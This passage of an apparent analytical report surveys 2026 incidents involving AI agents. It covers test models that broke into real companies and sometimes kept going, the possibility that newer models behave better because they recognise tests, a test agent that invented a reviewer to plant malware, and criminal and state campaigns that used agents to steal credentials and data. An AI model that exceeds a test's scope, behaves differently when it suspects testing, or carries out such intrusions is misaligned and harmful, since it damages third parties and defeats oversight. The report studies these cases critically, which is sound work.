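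Newer models may also behave better because they recognise tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on this. In Anthropic's exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often than Mythos 5 that they were in a simulation, which counts against test recognition as the main explanation there. But in AISI's exercises, the newer models suspected a test more often. The training experiment shows that training can reduce the problem, but it does not show that training accounts for the whole improvement.

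### METR's investigation

Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. This is a wider remit than METR had at OpenAI.

METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a separate METR document that is easy to mistake for them. It assesses a report that Anthropic wrote in August and is based on that report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it removed nothing. For now, the experiments on the four incidents remain Anthropic's own, although outsiders can read the Mythos 5 transcript and judge that case for themselves.

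### What Google and Meta have confirmed

Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May 2026 during a capture-the-flag exercise run by Irregular. Google confirmed the intrusions on 18 September, the day the Wall Street Journal first reported them (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). As in the Opus 4.7 case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Gemini got into one system by guessing passwords and the other two with credentials it had found in a public repository. Irregular told the Journal that the model was not supposed to have internet access.

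Heather Adkins, Google's vice president for security engineering, said that Gemini had thought the targets were within the scope of its test and had stopped in all three cases when it realised they were real companies (The Straits Times, *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, 2026). Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026) reports that Gemini retrieved no information. If so, these incidents did less harm than Claude's.

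Gemini stopped in all three incidents, which is also a better record than Claude's. But Anthropic gave similar reassurance about its research model in July, and replays later showed that the model usually carried on. The accounts of the Gemini incidents include no transcripts or replays that would allow the same check. They also leave out which version of Gemini was involved, which companies it entered, and how much it did before it stopped.

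Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July. Google therefore appears to have known about the incidents for about seven weeks before publicly confirming them, although it says it made sure the three companies were aware.

Even less is public about Meta. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and The Straits Times lists the incident among those linked to Irregular. Meta said the model did not escape an isolated test environment (a sandbox) and that the incident was not a sophisticated cyberattack. That statement rules out very little, since Claude and Gemini also went through open connections and mostly used basic techniques. It is unclear from Meta's brief description what the model took or whether it stopped by itself.

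Irregular said that the Gemini incident involved the same issue that had affected other laboratories. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations about internet access. Because a shared error put the agents online, the incidents are not independent evidence that models from several developers tend to break out of tests. The models differed mainly in what they did once online.

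Anthropic now asks outside testers to keep hacking exercises offline by default, check the connection before each one, confirm that the task can be solved, and monitor the agent as it works. It also wants limits written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of statements that there is no access. If someone has left the connection open, an agent told that it has no access has a reason to think the real internet is a simulation, whereas an instruction not to use the internet still applies.

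## Spies and extortion groups seen by Anthropic and Google in 2026

Spies and criminals also used agents in 2026, against victims they had picked. They took far more data than Claude, Gemini and Meta's model had taken during tests, when the models entered companies that nobody had chosen as targets. Anthropic described several of the spies' and criminals' attacks in its September report, and Google published other cases in September and November. In October, the security company NorForge came across another large campaign because the attackers had left their control panels open to the internet.

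### Russian-speaking spies in Ukraine and Europe

Anthropic tracks one espionage group as GTG-20006. At least one of its operators speaks Russian, and its targets and methods fit Russian state espionage. Anthropic also considers its findings consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the hackers behind the 2020 SolarWinds campaign. Anthropic was more certain in November 2025, when it attributed the GTG-1002 campaign to the Chinese state with "high confidence".

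The group's planning, scouting and live attacks covered more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They included ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies, think tanks and defence companies. The figure counts every organisation targeted, whether or not the group broke in. The group also scanned the email and remote-access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations, so the figure is either a cautious minimum or leaves out some of the scouting.

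The group stole email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It copied mailboxes at two or more makers of drone parts. It also stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. It broke into at least three companies that run guest WiFi for hotels to reach particular guests, such as Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers.

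Phishing, which means sending deceptive messages to get people to hand over access, had the least human involvement in Anthropic's account. Agents researched and registered web addresses, set up servers, sent the emails and watched for victims. The human operator stepped in mainly to revise the written instructions that guided this work.

People were more involved in the break-ins. Agents ran commands on victims' systems, collected credentials and moved between machines "under the actor's direction", which could mean anything from setting a general goal to ordering each step. Agents then extracted and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

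Anthropic could read what the operators asked Claude to do, so it is a good source on this division of labour, although it gives no percentage for the agents' share. Its account of the damage is harder to check because it names none of the victims. Microsoft also published a report on the method used in the hotel attacks in July 2026, under the name CaptiveCrunch.

### Data theft by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

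ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing data in bulk and threatening to publish it unless the victim pays. Anthropic uses the label GTG-50014 for several clusters of people it suspects are affiliates of the collective. Each cluster had its own tools and habits, but Anthropic judges that they all belonged to one operation.

One affiliate broke into a provider of online business software and extracted data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. It then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which keep users signed in and may let a thief enter an account without a password. The sets came from more than 40 corporate tenants, the separate areas that companies have within Microsoft's cloud login service. The copying took about 34 hours, and agents did "nearly all of the work".

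These figures are easy to overstate. The 34 hours apparently cover the theft of the tokens, not the original break-in at the software provider. The 40 tenants are companies whose tokens the attackers held, and Anthropic does not say how many of those companies they entered. Anthropic also gives no breakdown of "nearly all of the work", just as it gave none for the 80 to 90% it reported for the 2025 campaign.

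The operators mostly set general goals, such as using a particular credential or retrieving data from a broad set of targets. The agent then examined the victim's systems, wrote and ran scripts, summarised the results and repeated the cycle until it had finished. Anthropic writes that very often the operator may not have understood the systems under attack. In the 2025 campaign, the operators had to judge whether Claude's findings were true. A data thief can be less careful, because a database of customer records is worth taking even if the thief doesn't understand how it works.

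Other thefts by the affiliates were larger. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press the victim to pay. They also reached airline systems holding tens of millions of passenger records, though Anthropic does not say that they copied the records. The operators claimed they could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. Nobody has publicly confirmed that claim, and extortionists have reason to exaggerate.

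At one software company, the thieves went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another case, they started with a single stolen developer token and had full control of the victim's cloud systems about three hours later. Anthropic gives no time for comparable thefts by the same people without AI, so these figures do not show how much the agents sped up the attacks.

The attackers got some of their computing for free. During several intrusions, affiliates stole the keys their victims used to pay for AI services. They used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The same report describes a lone activist who targeted European political parties and ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

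Anthropic concludes from its cases that sophistication no longer reliably signals who is behind an attack. One case is GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking espionage group that included two undergraduates and targeted about 50 organisations. But one operator had interned at a security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive hacking, so the group had some expertise. The case is better evidence that a small team can run a large campaign than that skill no longer matters.

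### Credentials stolen in under six hours

Google owns Mandiant, a firm that organisations call in after a break-in, so it investigates attacks from the victim's side as well as through its own AI products. A Mandiant case from the second quarter of 2026 became the best-known example from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 8 September 2026.

SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that investigators traced the theft to a suspected financially motivated attacker. The attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and then built a group of agents there from an AI coding chatbot and a set of written instructions. The agents collected thousands of credentials in under six hours. Channel Insider's *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk* adds that the system ran its own scans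 and fixed its own errors "without manual oversight".

Press accounts differ on what the six hours include. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the agents also carried out the original break-in, and the six hours cover the whole attack. SiliconANGLE puts the break-in before the attacker had assembled the agents, which would mean that a person, or at least something other than these agents, broke in.

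SiliconANGLE also reports that the agents' playbooks were "preconfigured". Someone had therefore prepared part of the operation in advance, so it is less remarkable that the attacker reportedly planned, built and ran it in under six hours. The speed of the harvest is still striking, since the agents handled errors that would normally have required a person to step in.

"Thousands of credentials" doesn't tell us the number of victims either, because a single organisation can hold thousands of keys and passwords. Many of them may also be out of date or open nothing of value. For the same reasons, the figure isn't useful for comparison with the ShinyHunters case, where the attackers took fewer login tokens from more than 40 companies.

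Mandiant's investigators call the model in attacks of this kind "a participant rather than an advisor" in *AI risk and resilience* (2026), also from September. That description fits the six-hour case, in which the attacker still decided to steal credentials and wrote down how to do it, while the agents handled whatever came up during the attack.

### Google's claim of an attack without people

Google made a stronger claim on 16 November, in the next edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Google's analysts believe they have found the first attack that AI ran with no person involved at any stage, according to Otto's CyberScoop report, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026).

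The system behind it, which Google calls exploit_agent, follows security updates to widely used software. When a maker fixes a flaw, the agents write an attack on that flaw and launch it without waiting for approval. The victims are therefore sites that have not yet installed the update, a common and old weakness. The agents shorten the time a site's owner has to install it.

The evidence comes from a staging server, a machine on which attackers keep their tools and stolen data. Faisal (2026) writes in *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* that the attackers had left it exposed. Otto reports that it held victim data pointing to French websites in media, entertainment and education. This data indicates that somebody had used the system against real sites. Investigators also found scripts for the later stages of an intrusion, such as exploring a network and guessing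 passwords.

The same evidence is weaker support for the claim that no person was involved. Code can show that a system is able to launch attacks by itself, but showing that it did so in a particular case would require records that follow one attack from the security update to the stolen data, with no human command in between. Otto mentions no such records. The attackers also hosted some of the system's models themselves, so no AI provider would have transcripts from those.

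Google's wording is narrower than the CyberScoop headline. In the sentence Otto quotes, Google claims full automation only for "vulnerability discovery and exploitation". That covers finding a flaw and getting in, but not what happens afterwards, and it is unclear from the scripts on the server whether an agent or a person ran them. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) and *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) are headlines closer to what Google found.

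A person also had to set up the system. One configuration file has instructions on where to enter the keys for AI services. Somebody supplied those keys, ran the servers and presumably decided which software to watch. exploit_agent is thus an extreme case of the operator role, in which a person chooses the kind of target and the agents do the rest.

Much less is known about the people responsible. Google described them as Russian-speaking because of comments in the code, but did not name a group or a state. Such comments show the language of whoever wrote the code or an earlier version that others copied, and they are not evidence of government backing.

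Otto's account also doesn't identify any victims or give the number of breached sites. That number would be useful because AI-written attack code often fails. Google found that hundreds of supposed attacks appeared within days of the 21 October fix for two flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. If exploit_agent fails as often, it may need to try many sites to get into a few.

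Google also has a commercial interest here. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a companion post headlined "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived", promotes a Google security product that uses Gemini. This is a reason to rely more on Google's description of the evidence than on its use of the word "first", though not a reason to doubt that the server existed. Sysdig had already used "first" in the summer for the JadePuffer ransomware operation.

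### The October campaign against online shops

Four weeks before Google's announcement, news outlets reported that agents had attacked more than 1,200 websites and breached over 100 companies, at about $50 per break-in. Reuters broke the story on 19 October with *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (Satter, 2026). Satter had an advance copy of research by Snorre Fagerland, NorForge's principal threat researcher.

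*Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) describes a search for open control panels of Cairn, a free program that coordinates agents until they reach a stated goal. Legitimate security testers also use Cairn. Snorre got the idea from a September report by the Israeli firm Gambit Security, which had found Cairn among the tools of criminals attacking online marketplaces. Within days he had identified more than 20 panels that were probably malicious.

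Fourteen of the panels appeared to belong to one Chinese-language operation with more than 1,100 attack projects. Its targets were mostly in the US, Japan and Australia. The attackers seemed to want lasting access to online shops and their payment systems so they could make money from it later.

Satter attributes the activity to one hacker. NorForge's report uses the words "cluster" and "group", and connects the panels through their targets, language and instructions. One person could have produced all of that, but so could several people sharing a method, so the evidence does not establish the "one hacker" of the headlines.

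Satter identified the victims by going through the panels himself. The farm equipment maker Deere told him it had taken "necessary remediation actions" and had no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, confirmed a break-in at a separate site that carried only product support information. Two smaller businesses also acknowledged a compromise. The engine maker Cummins was still investigating a report about a site run for it by a supplier.

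Those replies make the panels credible, but they cover only a few of the 100 or more companies. For the others, the evidence is the agents' own records, and Claude had falsely reported some successes in 2025. Satter could not establish how much data the attackers took. The SharkNinja reply also suggests that attackers who broke into a company's website may not have reached its other systems.

The human operator's instructions on tactics were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. The target lists also appeared to be generated automatically. A typical task listed shopping sites in four countries, all with traffic in a set range, after software had checked that each site accepted orders.

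Cairn lets a person add hints while the agents work, so the operator may have helped with some of the break-ins but cannot have supervised them all closely. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours, so a hundred of them would take about 2,300 hours, and the campaign had been running for about three weeks. On average, nearly five successful break-ins were in progress at any moment, alongside a much larger number of failed attempts.

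Fagerland estimated that the campaign had used about $5,000 worth of AI services. That averages $50 for each of the 100 breaches, including the cost of all the failed attempts. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) gives the cost per project as about $5, whether or not the agents got in.

The estimate excludes servers, the time spent setting up the panels and the work of turning access into money. The agents appeared to run on a mixture of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code, and the estimate is based on the normal price for these. An attacker with stolen keys, like the ShinyHunters affiliates, might have paid less. Even if the true cost were several times higher, it would still be small for a day of persistent work against one company.

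**Whether Google described the same campaign.** The published details suggest that exploit_agent and the October campaign were separate operations. exploit_agent has Russian comments in its code, and the data on its server came from French media, entertainment and education sites. The October campaign used Chinese instructions and attacked online shops in the US, Canada, Japan and Australia. exploit_agent also starts from a new security update and looks for sites that lack it, whereas the Cairn agents started from a chosen site and looked for any way in.

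Google mentioned Cairn in November, but in connection with other activity. Otto reports that Google saw Cairn and similar free programs in attacks on an American aerospace organisation and on organisations across Asia. Some of these attacks might overlap with the Japanese part of NorForge's campaign, but anyone can download Cairn, so its use in both is poor evidence that the same operator was behind them.

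Fagerland's findings also call into question Google's claim to a first. He told Satter that agents had carried out complex intrusions from start to finish without human intervention, in a campaign that began on 25 September. Google may have meant something more specific, such as automatically turning a security update into an attack. Otherwise, the October campaign has at least as good a claim to being first, with more victims and several confirmations.

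### Speed, victims, cost and human control

| Case | Speed | Victims | Cost of the AI | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | – | More than 20 organisations targeted, mail taken from at least eight | – | Directed the break-ins and revised the phishing instructions |
| GTG-50014, token theft | About 34 hours | More than 40 companies lost login tokens | – | Set general goals |
| Google's six-hour case | Under six hours | Thousands of credentials | – | Prepared the playbooks, and probably broke in first |
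| exploit_agent | – | French websites, number unknown | – | Set up the system and supplied access to AI models |
| October campaign | About 23 hours per successful break-in | More than 100 companies | About $5,000, or $50 per break-in | Gave brief instructions and set the type of target |

These times measure different tasks, so they can't be ranked against each other. The six-hour and 34-hour figures cover the theft of credentials after an attacker was already inside, while the 23-hour figure covers the search for a way in. That search is probably harder, and the agents in the October campaign could be slow at it because so many were working at once.

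The October campaign is also the only one of the five with a known number of attempts. About one in 12 succeeded, but at around $4 or $5 per attempt, a criminal can ignore the failures and add more targets. GTG-20006 could not work this way, because a spy who wants the plans of a particular drone cannot substitute other targets. This may partly explain why people were more closely involved in the espionage break-ins than in the attacks on websites.

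Both the amount and the kind of human involvement had changed since 2025. The GTG-1002 operators approved individual steps, whereas in most of the 2026 cases people wrote standing instructions and let the agents apply them to one victim after another. People still decided what sort of victim to attack and what to do with the proceeds. In the extortion cases the operators made the threats, and the October attackers were apparently still collecting access that they could profit from later.

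These cases are not representative of ordinary misuse, as Anthropic acknowledges of its own. Cybersecurity Dive's summary of Google's September report includes simpler examples. An Iranian-linked group used Gemini and other AI tools to find email addresses, translate text and prepare deceptive messages, and a Chinese-linked group asked models to profile its targets and write malware. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat group, told reporters that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". His assumption covers any use of AI, and most of that use may resemble the Iranian group's translations more than exploit_agent.

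NorForge's cases are unrepresentative in a different way, because its search could find only attackers careless enough to leave a dashboard open. NorForge saw no obvious state-sponsored activity, and Fagerland suspects that state groups know how to secure their dashboards. Gambit Security's findings suggest that the campaign Fagerland found was not isolated. Satter reports that Gambit had documented agent-driven break-ins at seven organisations in August and at 25 companies in September, where the thieves took at least 600,000 credit card records.

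## Attacks reported by the organisations hit: Taiwan, Switzerland and Perplexity

In the second half of 2026, Taiwan's government, several Swiss organisations and the AI company Perplexity reported that AI agents had attacked their systems. A victim can usually see which of its machines an attacker touched, but not who or what was giving the commands. In Taiwan and at Perplexity, investigators recovered files the attackers had left online, which provide direct evidence of what the agents did. The Swiss authorities have published no comparable evidence.

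### Taiwan: what the ministry confirmed

On 12 August, Dream described a hacking campaign against an unnamed Asian government. The Financial Times identified the target as Taiwan, and Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs responded the next day. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) reports that the ministry's monitoring units had detected an "abnormal attack" on government agencies in July, and that its cybersecurity institute had begun issuing alerts on 20 July. The ministry found that the attackers were overseas and had combined manual work with AI agents such as OpenClaw, a free agent program. It said the affected agencies had dealt with the problem.

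In press accounts of that statement, the ministry does not mention stolen data. But the July issue of MODA's monthly security bulletin, *資通安全網路月報* (2026), reports that attackers got into a cloud service and that data leaked. It also names a second free program, Hermes Agent. The bulletin therefore gives official support to Dream's account of the tools and the data loss, but not to Dream's figures.

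| | Ministry of Digital Affairs | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the attack | July | 12 waves over about four days in early July |
| Role of AI | Agents combined with manual work | "Near-autonomous" |
| Tools | OpenClaw and Hermes Agent | OpenClaw and Hermes |
| Loss | Data leaked from a cloud service | 85 accounts and more than 2,500 personnel records |
| Origin | Overseas | Probably a Chinese-speaking operator |

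Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) cites the Financial Times as saying that Dream was the first to detect the intrusion. The ministry's alerts began more than three weeks before Dream published anything, so Taiwan evidently did not learn of the attack from Dream's post. Dream may still have found the attackers' files before the alerts began.

Focus Taiwan repeats that the attackers "expanded their operations" to the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies, but neither it nor CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* describes a break-in at any of them. In the passage CyberScoop quotes, Dream says only that the agents scanned those organisations for weaknesses.

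### Taiwan: what Dream inferred about autonomy

Dream bases its case on the attackers' archive. According to SecureWorld, the system ran up to eight agents at once, each with its own target or technique. Between waves, the agents searched public sources for methods suited to the systems they were attacking, and the next wave used what they found. Dream concluded that the system could adapt without human intervention.

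The agents also checked their own findings and discarded seven false positives, including a supposed flaw that turned out to be a slow mail server. People had to check Claude's claims in the 2025 espionage campaign, so this would save labour, but the seven discarded findings don't show how many false positives the agents missed. The system also estimated a 99% chance that its stolen logins would open other internal systems, and 84 of the 85 did. SecureWorld does not report how its other forecasts turned out.

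The archive is good evidence that agents planned and carried out much of the work, but weaker evidence that no person intervened, because someone typing commands on another machine might have left no trace in it. The ministry's investigators, who saw the attack from the victims' side, concluded that people had done some of the work by hand, though they have not said which part. Dream declined to share its data with Reuters, so outsiders cannot compare the two sets of evidence.

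The accounts are compatible if people prepared the operation and did some of the hacking, while agents ran most of the waves. Dream wrote that a system like this must be carefully adjusted to the task. Cris Thomas, a researcher at the code security company Semgrep, told Reuters that a person still had to choose the victim and set the objective. Taiwan is therefore an operator case, and SecureWorld's phrase "fully autonomous" goes further than Dream's or the ministry's account.

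There is little evidence of where the attack came from. The attackers' internal reports were in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, while their analysis of the targets was in the traditional script used in Taiwan. This suggests that the operator spoke Chinese, but it doesn't indicate that a government was involved.

The ministry counted 145 incidents reported by government bodies in July, 62 of them from exercises. The total was 38% lower than in July 2025, but a single agent-run campaign can do serious damage while barely changing the count.

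### Switzerland: five attacks in a few days

Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced its first confirmed cases on 24 November. In May, the NCSC's *Use of AI in vulnerability management* (2026) had called the scale of autonomous attacks by AI "unclear".

The NCSC's November notice, *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, says the attackers used "Agentic Offensive Frameworks". It defines these as agents that independently look for weaknesses, choose tools, evaluate results, and plan and carry out the next steps. Security testers use the same software legitimately. Under this definition, the agent chooses the steps but a person can still choose the target, which again matches the operator role. The notice also says, more cautiously, that the attackers acted "with the assistance of" an agent. It does not say how much people did in any of the five cases, or how the agency established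 that agents were involved.

According to the notice, agents had got into the victims' systems in every case known to the agency. Two days later, its director, Florian Schütz, gave different figures to the public broadcaster SRF. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) gives them as five attacks, four of them successful. Three targeted operators of critical infrastructure, which includes electricity, water and telecommunications, and two of those succeeded. There were no major disruptions. The agency has not explained why the count changed, but a report of one failed attack between Tuesday and Thursday would be enough to explain it.

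The organisations attacked reported all five cases to the agency themselves. According to The Hacker News, they included small and medium-sized companies, which came forward voluntarily. The NCSC's *Cyberthreat level remains high* (2026) states that operators of critical infrastructure, by contrast, have had to report cyberattacks since 1 April 2025.

Five cases is a minimum, since companies with no duty to report can stay silent and some victims may not know that an agent attacked them. Organisations are also much more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt, so four break-ins in five cases don't show that agents succeed 80% of the time. In the October campaign against online shops, where the attackers' own records included the failures, about one attempt in 12 succeeded. The reporting duty may also explain why three of the five cases involve infrastructure.

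The agency has withheld the victims' names and has not said what the attackers took or how long the attacks lasted. Nobody has publicly identified the attackers. The notice mentions two agent programs, ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI, as examples of what is available, not as the tools used against Swiss victims.

It also says that the number of such agents "accessible via the internet" had almost doubled since October. The Hacker News takes this to mean freely available tools, but the wording could also refer to running copies of a few popular programs, which would be closer to a measure of use. Either way, the figure does not count attacks.

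In the same week, Italy's computer security response team reported that, in cases it had observed itself, agents had broken into a large number of systems within a few hours. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agencies exchange information, so their assessments are not fully independent, but Italy's is based partly on its own cases. Together, the Italian and British assessments make the Swiss reports more credible than the short notice would alone.

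### Perplexity: two weeks of failed attempts

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and sells agents, disclosed on 2 December that an AI agent had spent about two weeks trying to break into its systems. The agent was looking for credentials for Amazon's cloud, where Perplexity runs software. The main details come from The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026).

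The attacker created the first accounts on Perplexity's service between 24 and 28 October. On 2 November, Perplexity Computer, the company's own agent platform, flagged a wave of new accounts that were systematically probing its systems. At one point they sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, an average of roughly 60 a second, with a peak above 200. The attacking agent spread its work over more than 40 accounts and about 290 intermediate internet addresses, so that no single account showed the full extent of the probing.

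*Perplexity Fends Off AI-Driven Attack With 48,000 Requests in 13 Minutes* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes an agent that kept changing its approach when a defence stopped it. This behaviour looks more like the work of an agent than the request rate does, which is little evidence of skill because a simple script can send requests that fast. Perplexity says the agent never reached internal services, private customer data or the company's secrets.

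The investigation then led to a server that the attacker had left open to the internet. It held more than 10,000 files, including working records from Cairn, the free program used in the October campaign against online shops. The shared tool does not establish that the same people were responsible for both. A person apparently gave one instruction and the agents worked through a long list of jobs, hence the title of ThreatRoundup's *One Prompt, 276 Tasks* (2026).

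The files also showed successful attacks on two other companies. Markovic (2026), in *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies*, reports that the agent stole secrets from both, and The Hacker News specifies that these included cloud credentials. The attacker was after credentials that could run two of the newest AI models through Amazon Bedrock, a service that sells access to models from several developers, but ThreatRoundup notes that the attacker never obtained that access.

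Perplexity had unusually good evidence for a victim, because it had both its own logs and the attacker's files, but it is also the only source for nearly all of this account. It has not named the other two companies, so they have not confirmed the thefts, and Perplexity benefits from a story in which its own product raised the alarm. The open server makes outright exaggeration of the agent's role less likely, because the records of Cairn's work are more direct evidence than the speed of the requests.

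### Why attackers want an AI company's credentials

This attacker wanted access to a model. A stolen credential for a service like Bedrock lets a thief use expensive models while the victim pays the bill. It can also hide the thief, because the requests appear to come from an established business customer rather than a new account, which the provider might examine more closely. If the provider bans the account, the thief loses nothing it paid for.

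Attackers can use this kind of access for further attacks, as the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates did with stolen keys. An agent that steals model credentials therefore gains the means to run more agents, although nobody has shown that the Perplexity attacker planned to use them for this.

AI companies are attractive targets because their products connect to many models and cloud services, and each connection needs a credential. Some products also fetch outside web pages or run code for customers, which gives an attacker more places to probe. Perplexity's attacker concentrated on such features.

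Suppliers can be even more useful to a thief, since a single supplier may hold the keys or data of many customers. Techstrong TV's *AI Agents Break Every Security Model* cites a supply-chain attack on LiteLLM, software that passes requests from applications to many models, and a breach at Mercor, which supplies AI laboratories with people who produce training data. Both cases illustrate why suppliers are valuable targets, whether or not agents carried out the attacks.

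### A Spanish company and a 14-minute attack

Two other reports come with much less evidence. Fadilpašić (2026) reported on 17 September, in *Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans*, that an agent had scanned a company in Spain for weaknesses and then accessed files and data. The sequence resembles the other cases, and the agent got further than Perplexity's attacker did. But the investigation was still under way, so calling the agent "autonomous" was a preliminary judgement.

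David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, is the founder and chief executive of the security firm TrustedSec (TrustedSec, *OpenAI Agents Hack Hugging Face*, 2026). On CNN in November, he said he was responding to a live breach at a customer he did not name. He said agents had probed the company's systems, logged in with valid credentials, exploited a flaw in its two-factor authentication (a second check after the password), taken a substantial amount of data and encrypted the entire file system. According to Kennedy, the attack took 14 minutes and the company noticed nothing for about four and a half hours.

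International Business Times UK's *Living on Borrowed Time* (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified the incident. The company is anonymous, and there is no public report, log or ransom note to examine. Kennedy's firm also sells help against attacks like this one. He may well be right, though. He was apparently working on the case, and companies in the middle of a breach rarely allow outsiders to publish evidence.

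Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents, adds no independent evidence for the story. It rates the case four out of five for severity and lists eight facts with supporting quotations, but all eight come from the International Business Times article, which relays what Kennedy said on television. The entry gives its number of sources as one. The article is also inconsistent about the number of agents. Its subheading mentions more than 30, but a passage quoted in the register refers to more than 30 "types" of agent, which could mean far more.

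Even if every detail of Kennedy's account is correct, the 14 minutes may leave out an important part of the attack. The agents used valid credentials, and Kennedy does not explain how the attacker got them. Somebody may have stolen or bought them days earlier.

Speed doesn't show that AI was involved, either. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) points out that WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware that spread from computer to computer by itself, reached an estimated 3 to 16 million machines without a language model. A 14-minute attack is evidence of automation, but other evidence would be needed to show that an agent carried it out.

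Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* also describes a ransomware case at an unnamed company. Unit 42, the investigation team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that agents used more than 50 techniques from MITRE's catalogue and did work that would normally take people around two weeks. The attacker told Unit 42 during ransom negotiations that AI had been used. That admission is weak evidence by itself, but Unit 42 had also examined the intrusion. It put specific claims in writing and can be held to them, whereas Kennedy's account was a few sentences in an interview.

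### Detection, response and ordinary defences

| Case | First sign | Time to detection | What the attackers got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Unusual activity seen by government monitors | Alerts roughly two weeks after the attack waves | Accounts and personnel records, according to Dream |
| Switzerland | – | – | Access in four of five cases |
| Perplexity | A wave of new accounts probing its systems | Five to nine days after the first accounts appeared | Nothing |
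| Kennedy's customer | An outage | About four and a half hours | Data and an encrypted file system, according to Kennedy |

How fast a defender must react depends on how much an attacker can do before anyone notices. Perplexity took days to notice its attacker but lost nothing. The agent kept failing, which gave the company time. Kennedy's customer reportedly took hours to notice and lost a great deal.

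The agent repeatedly tried to make Perplexity's servers fetch internal information for it. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said that the servers check where each outgoing connection actually leads at the moment they make it, and that this check stopped every attempt. AI helped to detect the attack, but a fixed rule in ordinary software blocked it. This fits MalwareTech's advice to stop trying to fight AI with AI better than it fits the view of the security vendors who told SecureWorld that defenders need AI of their own.

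The other cases show which defences were missing, because the attackers got in. In Taiwan, the agents guessed predictable passwords, and nearly all the accounts they obtained then gave them access to further internal systems without a second check. Multi-factor authentication, which the Swiss agency wants on every internal system reachable from the internet, would have made both steps harder. Kennedy says his customer had it, but a flaw let the agents past.

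The Swiss agency tells companies to install critical updates for internet-facing systems within 24 hours. That deadline is hard for a small business to meet, but attackers such as the group behind exploit_agent use published updates to develop attacks. Updates would have done little against Taiwan's weak passwords or the test features left running on live systems. *Swiss cyber chief* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Schütz's reassurance that agents "cannot get into a system" without a flaw. This is accurate only if "flaw" includes mistakes like these, which few organisations avoid entirely.

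Taiwan responded to this kind of neglect after the ministry found that the agents had used backup and test systems to reach other systems. A national alert, which the Taiwanese university STUST reposted as *因應前沿AI資安威脅及資安事件,請各機關採取應對措施* (2026), gave agencies one month to shut down websites they no longer needed and take test and backup systems off the public internet. It also told them to isolate old equipment that no longer receives security updates, or set a date for replacing it. Removing forgotten servers is more worthwhile now because an agent can try all of them, whereas attackers previously had to choose where to spend their time.

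Detection is harder to fix with a checklist. Italy's response team warned that each of an agent's actions can look like normal traffic. SANS describes the same problem in the Hugging Face breach, where each early probe was too minor to trigger an escalation. Perplexity had to connect dozens of accounts before the pattern was clear. SANS recommends planting fake credentials and systems. Legitimate users have no reason to touch them, so a single attempt to use one is a strong warning. SANS also argues that agents have trouble telling the fakes from real ones. None of the organisations here has reported catching an agent this way.

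## Undisclosed agents in open-source projects and trials of AI-run deception

Agents also appeared in open-source projects in 2026, outside any test, under names that revealed nothing about who was running them. AISI's test agent had tried to plant malware in such a project using an invented reviewer. Nobody has reported malware in the three cases below, but in two of them a project accepted an agent's code without knowing where it came from.

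### Why open-source projects are exposed

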